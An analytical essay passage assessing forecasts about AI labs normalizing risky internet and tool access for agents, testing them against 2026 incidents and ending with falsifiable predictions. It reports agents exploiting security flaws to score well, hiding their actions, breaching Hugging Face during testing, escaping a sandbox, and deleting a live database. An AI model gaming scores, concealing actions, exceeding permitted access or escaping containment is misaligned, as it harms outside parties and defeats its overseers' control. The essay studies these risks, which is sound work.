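A falling accident rate also misleads people in Bostrom's 2014 scenario. Karnofsky adds that the rate would mislead them because the company's own repairs hide the problem.

He gave the story no dates and wrote that "it's very unlikely that the details will match the future", so it would be unfair to grade it as a forecast. Some of it has happened anyway. In 2026, agents exploited security flaws to get a good score. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, it defended the decision with much the same argument about competitors that the colleague makes in the story. Many of the agents on METR's list of incidents hid what they had done, so the worry about AIs learning to avoid detection has some basis.

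The reassuring chart has mostly not appeared. Incidents became more serious as models improved, and the companies published many of them and paused some work. The closest match is the falling rate of successful attacks on Anthropic's browser agent, but Anthropic measured that rate by deliberately attacking the agent, which gives much better evidence than counting the incidents people happened to notice. The prediction could still come true, because the later parts of the story involve AIs as good as top scientists at some research.

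Karnofsky's story also has two causes, false reassurance and competition. If companies did deploy AI too widely, the story wouldn't help much in deciding which cause was responsible.

A reader who thought the story was unlikely predicted in reply that developers would separate the AI that makes a plan from the system that carries it out. The reader also predicted that developers wouldn't let mostly untested AIs act unmonitored, partly because of legal liability, and that people would easily notice most failures.

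Karnofsky answered that such an arrangement was slower and more complicated than telling an AI what to do and giving it "access to a terminal/browser". Developers add checks while AIs are unreliable because they would otherwise get bad results. As AIs improve, this reason disappears, and he expected "a constant temptation to skimp on independent checks".

This reply was a better prediction than the story. In it, he identified the two kinds of access that mattered and when the pressure to drop the checks would grow. Hobbyists began giving AI systems this access with Auto-GPT in the spring of 2023, so he predicted the access itself only shortly before it happened. But he also predicted the way Claude Code's users would later turn off its permission prompts. He attributed this to convenience, which can lead people to drop checks even when they judge the danger correctly.

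The reader was partly right as well. Hugging Face disclosed its breach before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible, and California has since sued OpenAI. But the prospect of a lawsuit didn't stop OpenAI from running the tests.

### Rehberger's warning

In his December 2025 essay, Johann Rehberger is more exact about the cause. He argues that companies relax because "it worked last time". The security specialist Adam Shostack, in *Secure By Design roundup* (2026), quotes him as saying that "we can observe the drift of normalization occurring in real-time", so his claim was mostly about 2025. Shostack agreed, and thought people were accepting defences for AI that would be shocking in any other context.

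The essay is vague as a forecast, since the passages that Shostack and Willison quote give no date or number. Someone could read it as predicting that companies would remove more human oversight, and eight months later Anthropic made automated checks the default on several Claude Code plans. But Anthropic did this after an experiment in which human testers missed most of the dangerous commands. "It worked last time" describes users who approve every prompt better than it describes Anthropic's decision, although boredom would also lead users to approve every prompt.

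The worst failures of 2026 were also different from the prompt injection that Rehberger feared, since no outsider planted text to hijack OpenAI's agents.

The events of 2026 are only indirect evidence on Willison's question of whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it did serious harm. After a widely reported breach, OpenAI and Anthropic removed live internet access from models in training but not from customers' agents, which strangers have the most reason to hijack.

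### Hindsight, and a prediction that may have caused itself

If people make 20 unrelated warnings and each has a 10% chance of coming true, there is an 88% chance that at least one will. People then remember the warnings that came true, and few now bring up the worries about GPT-2 and fake news. The account of the AI-box debate above has the same problem, because it comes from one side, fifteen years later, and Yudkowsky and Soares neither name nor quote a sceptic. A fair assessment would need a list of everyone's predictions from around 2010, including the wrong ones.

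Some people in the AI safety community object that their own side helped cause the outcome. As they tell it, Yudkowsky argued that no box could hold a superintelligent AI, technology optimists eventually believed him, and developers concluded that isolating AI systems wasn't worth the trouble. They wonder whether a strong campaign for isolation would have delayed Bing's chatbot and ChatGPT's plugins by a year or two.

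One of these critics had suggested training an AI on data with no information about humans or computers, keeping it in a sandbox, and selling the art and games it made. Worried colleagues replied that this wouldn't contain an extremely superhuman AI. Some months later, those colleagues thought the proposal sounded reasonable compared with what companies were doing.

Jacob Hilton's argument that only very strict isolation would help much is close to what Yudkowsky had said, which gives this objection a little support. But companies had strong commercial reasons to connect their models to the internet, and would probably have resisted any campaign against it. And some people did object, as the reaction to WebGPT shows.

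The critics are more convincing about the argument itself. "Safe but useless" leaves out boxes that are fairly safe and fairly useful, which are worth having even if a superintelligence could escape from them. For its first eighteen days, Codex had no internet access during its tasks, but it could still write software. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models on saved web pages. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI addestra l'AI senza Internet dopo le evasioni degli agenti* reports that agents lose something without live browsing, which does a lot to make them more capable. But OpenAI's substitute has its own search index and message board, so the agents can still practise much of what they would do online.

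### Do companies always grant useful access?

The simplest forecast is that companies will always give AI systems access to the internet and tools if it is useful. This forecast doesn't depend on companies becoming complacent, and it would have correctly predicted web browsing in ChatGPT, internet access for Codex, and Claude Code.

The pattern has also failed to hold in some cases where caution was expensive or slowed companies' work. Immediately after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on research computers for some work that involved executing code. OpenAI wrote in August that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". In November it still considered offline training the responsible approach, given the state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security at the time.

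If the forecast said "eventually" instead of "always", nothing could disprove it. A more useful version is that companies give customers any access that works well enough to sell, and mainly restrict access to their own research. Even this has exceptions, such as Anthropic's decision in April 2026 not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict nearly the opposite. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity, which took decades to raise productivity because factory owners first had to redesign their factories. They expect AI to spread slowly too, especially in "high-consequence tasks", where they predict that slow diffusion "will continue to be the norm".

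Their evidence comes from AI that people already use for serious decisions. They collected about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour or outcomes, such as who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most rely on decades-old statistical methods, partly because it is hard to test a complex model for every situation in which it will be used.

A sepsis detection tool from the medical software company Epic seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly identifying cases that doctors had already detected.

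Narayanan and Kapoor also think the market often rewards caution. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because companies couldn't safely let unreliable cars learn on busy roads. Waymo, which expanded carefully, is now ahead of its rivals. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. On this view, organisations give AI more responsibility only after it has performed reliably in less critical work.

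They were right about permission prompts. They wrote that requiring a person to approve every action usually "devolves into the human acting as a rubber stamp" or loses to a less safe competitor. Claude Code's users approved nearly everything, and many then turned the prompts off.

Programming agents are harder to fit into Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because people adopted these agents quickly and a command line gives the agents access to millions of lines of important software. They could reply that programming is usually low-stakes, since programmers can undo most mistakes, and that hospitals and airlines are still slow to adopt AI. This is partly right, but the stakes depend on what the agent can reach, and programmers don't always check. Replit's agent was building an ordinary business app when it deleted a live database.

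The Hugging Face breach is a bigger problem for them because they expect both the benefits and the risks of AI to come mainly from deployment, not development. OpenAI's agents did the damage during a test, so slow adoption by customers would not have protected Hugging Face.

Narayanan and Kapoor's account of when the market fails has held up better. They argue that companies race to cut safety when others bear the harm from accidents. A car crash is easy to trace to the manufacturer, which then loses customers, but the harms of social media are much harder to trace, and social media companies have taken less care. Developers of hosted AI agents keep logs, which makes these agents more like cars. Open-weight models are more like social media, because nobody can tell which model wrote a phishing email. They also exclude military AI from their predictions, and accept that one very powerful company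 could do too much damage before the market punished it.

### A test using dates

Barkett and colleagues suggest a way to tell learning from normalization of deviance. Changes to a company's safety policy should follow new safety information if the company is learning, and competitive events, such as a rival's release, if its standards are eroding. With normalization, they would also expect the rules to become more permissive over time and clauses about matching competitors to become more entrenched, whereas a company that is learning would refine or strengthen the thresholds at which safeguards apply. They would compare these changes with the accounts of people who left, such as the former OpenAI researchers Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo.

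They propose the test for written policies, but it can also be tried on decisions about access:

| Date | Decision | Direction | Event just before | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2019 | OpenAI publishes the largest GPT-2 | Looser | Others publish larger models; a survey finds little gain in credibility | No strong evidence of misuse, among others |
| Jul 2023 | OpenAI switches off browsing in ChatGPT | Tighter | Users get it to show paywalled pages | The same problem |
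| Apr 2025 | OpenAI says it may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a risky system without them | Looser | No single event | Its own precautions then prevent less harm |
| Jun 2025 | OpenAI lets Codex use the internet | Looser | GitHub and Google offer similar agents | Programmers need it |
| Aug 2025 | OpenAI publishes gpt-oss | Looser | Tests of a harmful version; strong Chinese models | The tests found it below the High threshold |
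| Nov 2025 | Anthropic offers Claude for Chrome to more customers | Looser | Successful attacks fall to about 1% | Better safeguards |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Looser | No single event | Stopping alone wouldn't help |
| Aug 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training | Tighter | The Hugging Face breach; signs that Astra is Critical | Both events |
| Aug 2026 | Meta publishes Muse Glimmer | Looser | Meta's newest closed model trails its rivals | The US and its allies should lead in open AI |
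| Aug 2026 | Anthropic makes auto mode the default on several plans | Looser | An automated check beats human testers | The same result |
| Sep–Oct 2026 | OpenAI pauses again, then trains offline | Tighter | An agent escapes a sandbox | Stronger safeguards needed |

All three times a company tightened its rules, it had just learned of a problem. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* connects the August pause to the breach and the evidence about Astra. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI also moved resources towards safety.

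Of the eight decisions to loosen restrictions, two followed new safety information alone, and two followed both safety information and progress by competitors. For the other four, either the timing or the stated reason points to competition. GPT-2 was the only case in which the company cited a lack of strong evidence of misuse as a reason.

Companies seem to tighten rules after incidents and to loosen them for several reasons, most often competition. But eleven decisions can't establish much. If the three tightenings were scattered at random among the eleven, there would be a 6% chance that all three would fall among the five decisions that followed only safety information. The tightenings also aren't independent, since two came from one company within three months of a single breach. And the sample is limited to well-documented decisions, whereas a proper one would include the times when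 a company considered loosening a rule but kept it.

Competitive events are also too common to be strong evidence on their own. If rivals release something important three times a month, at random, there is about a 75% chance of such a release in the two weeks before any given decision, whatever caused the decision.

Safety information can mislead in the opposite direction, because a company can pay for a study of something it already wants to do. Under Barkett and colleagues' test, the decisions on gpt-oss and auto mode would count as learning, although the evidence doesn't show why the companies wanted those changes.

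A more basic flaw is that the test counts competition as a sign of normalization, but a company that knowingly takes a risk to keep up with a rival hasn't normalized that risk. At NASA, Mulloy repeatedly granted waivers after flights had landed safely. A company that similarly relaxed a rule only because nothing had gone wrong might have no event before its decision. So the test is better at separating learning from competition than at detecting erosion of caution.

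The wording of the policies doesn't settle the question either. OpenAI's clause about rivals and Anthropic's conditional pledge are what Barkett and colleagues expect under normalization, but OpenAI's rules became stricter after July 2026. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI had already committed not to deploy a High-level model until it had sufficiently reduced the risks, and it has since added safety cases for training and vetoes over individual runs.

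A better study would include every version of every company's policy. The researchers would publish their rules for classifying changes before they started. The people who judged whether a change made a policy looser or stricter wouldn't know when the change was made.

### Predictions that could fail

The evidence is good enough for some modest predictions, provided they say what would prove them wrong.

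The safest prediction is that when a hosted AI system visibly harms outsiders, its developer will withdraw some of its access within a month. OpenAI did this after the Hugging Face breach. In that case the harm was public, the victim was a real company, and OpenAI could change its own computers. The prediction would be wrong if, after a similar incident, the developer left all its models' access unchanged for a month.

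Most of the cuts to access will probably be in research and testing, where they lose a company fewer sales. In 2026 OpenAI took its models in training offline but kept live access for the agents that its staff and customers use. But in 2023 it switched off browsing for paying customers for almost three months. Customers now rely on agents much more, so a company would be more reluctant to do that today. This prediction is wrong if a company disables browsing or commands for all its customers for more than a month over a safety problem.

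A developer can't withdraw an open-weight model after someone uses it to cause serious and visible harm. The developer may delay its next model, but competitors will probably keep publishing theirs, and some will argue that holding back would make no difference. This prediction would be wrong if the leading open-weight developers in both the United States and China all withheld new models for six months after such an event.

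OpenAI's offline training tests whether a company will keep giving up useful access when this hurts its position. Anthropic has taken a similar step, so for now neither is much worse off than the other. If another company trains its agents on the live web and clearly pulls ahead, OpenAI will probably restore live access within six months. If it instead stays offline for a year, competition is a weaker force than many people think.

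The hardest thing to predict is how long caution lasts after an incident. One commitment may already have weakened. Anthropic promised to bring independent evaluators into the company with the same access as employees, and on September 12 Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this. OpenAI signed its first agreements two months later. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes them but thinks they fall short of the pledge.

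Apollo Research, for example, will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but it can't remove findings just because they are unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Mowshowitz hopes this is a first step towards the full commitment, and it may be.

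By the end of 2027, if there is no further serious incident, OpenAI will probably have loosened at least one of the precautions it adopted after July 2026. Its reason will matter more than the loosening. New tests showing that the sandboxes hold against stronger models would suggest that OpenAI had learned, while a rival's recent release would suggest that it was responding to competition. If OpenAI mainly cites a year without an escape, that will be the clearest example so far of a good record eroding caution.
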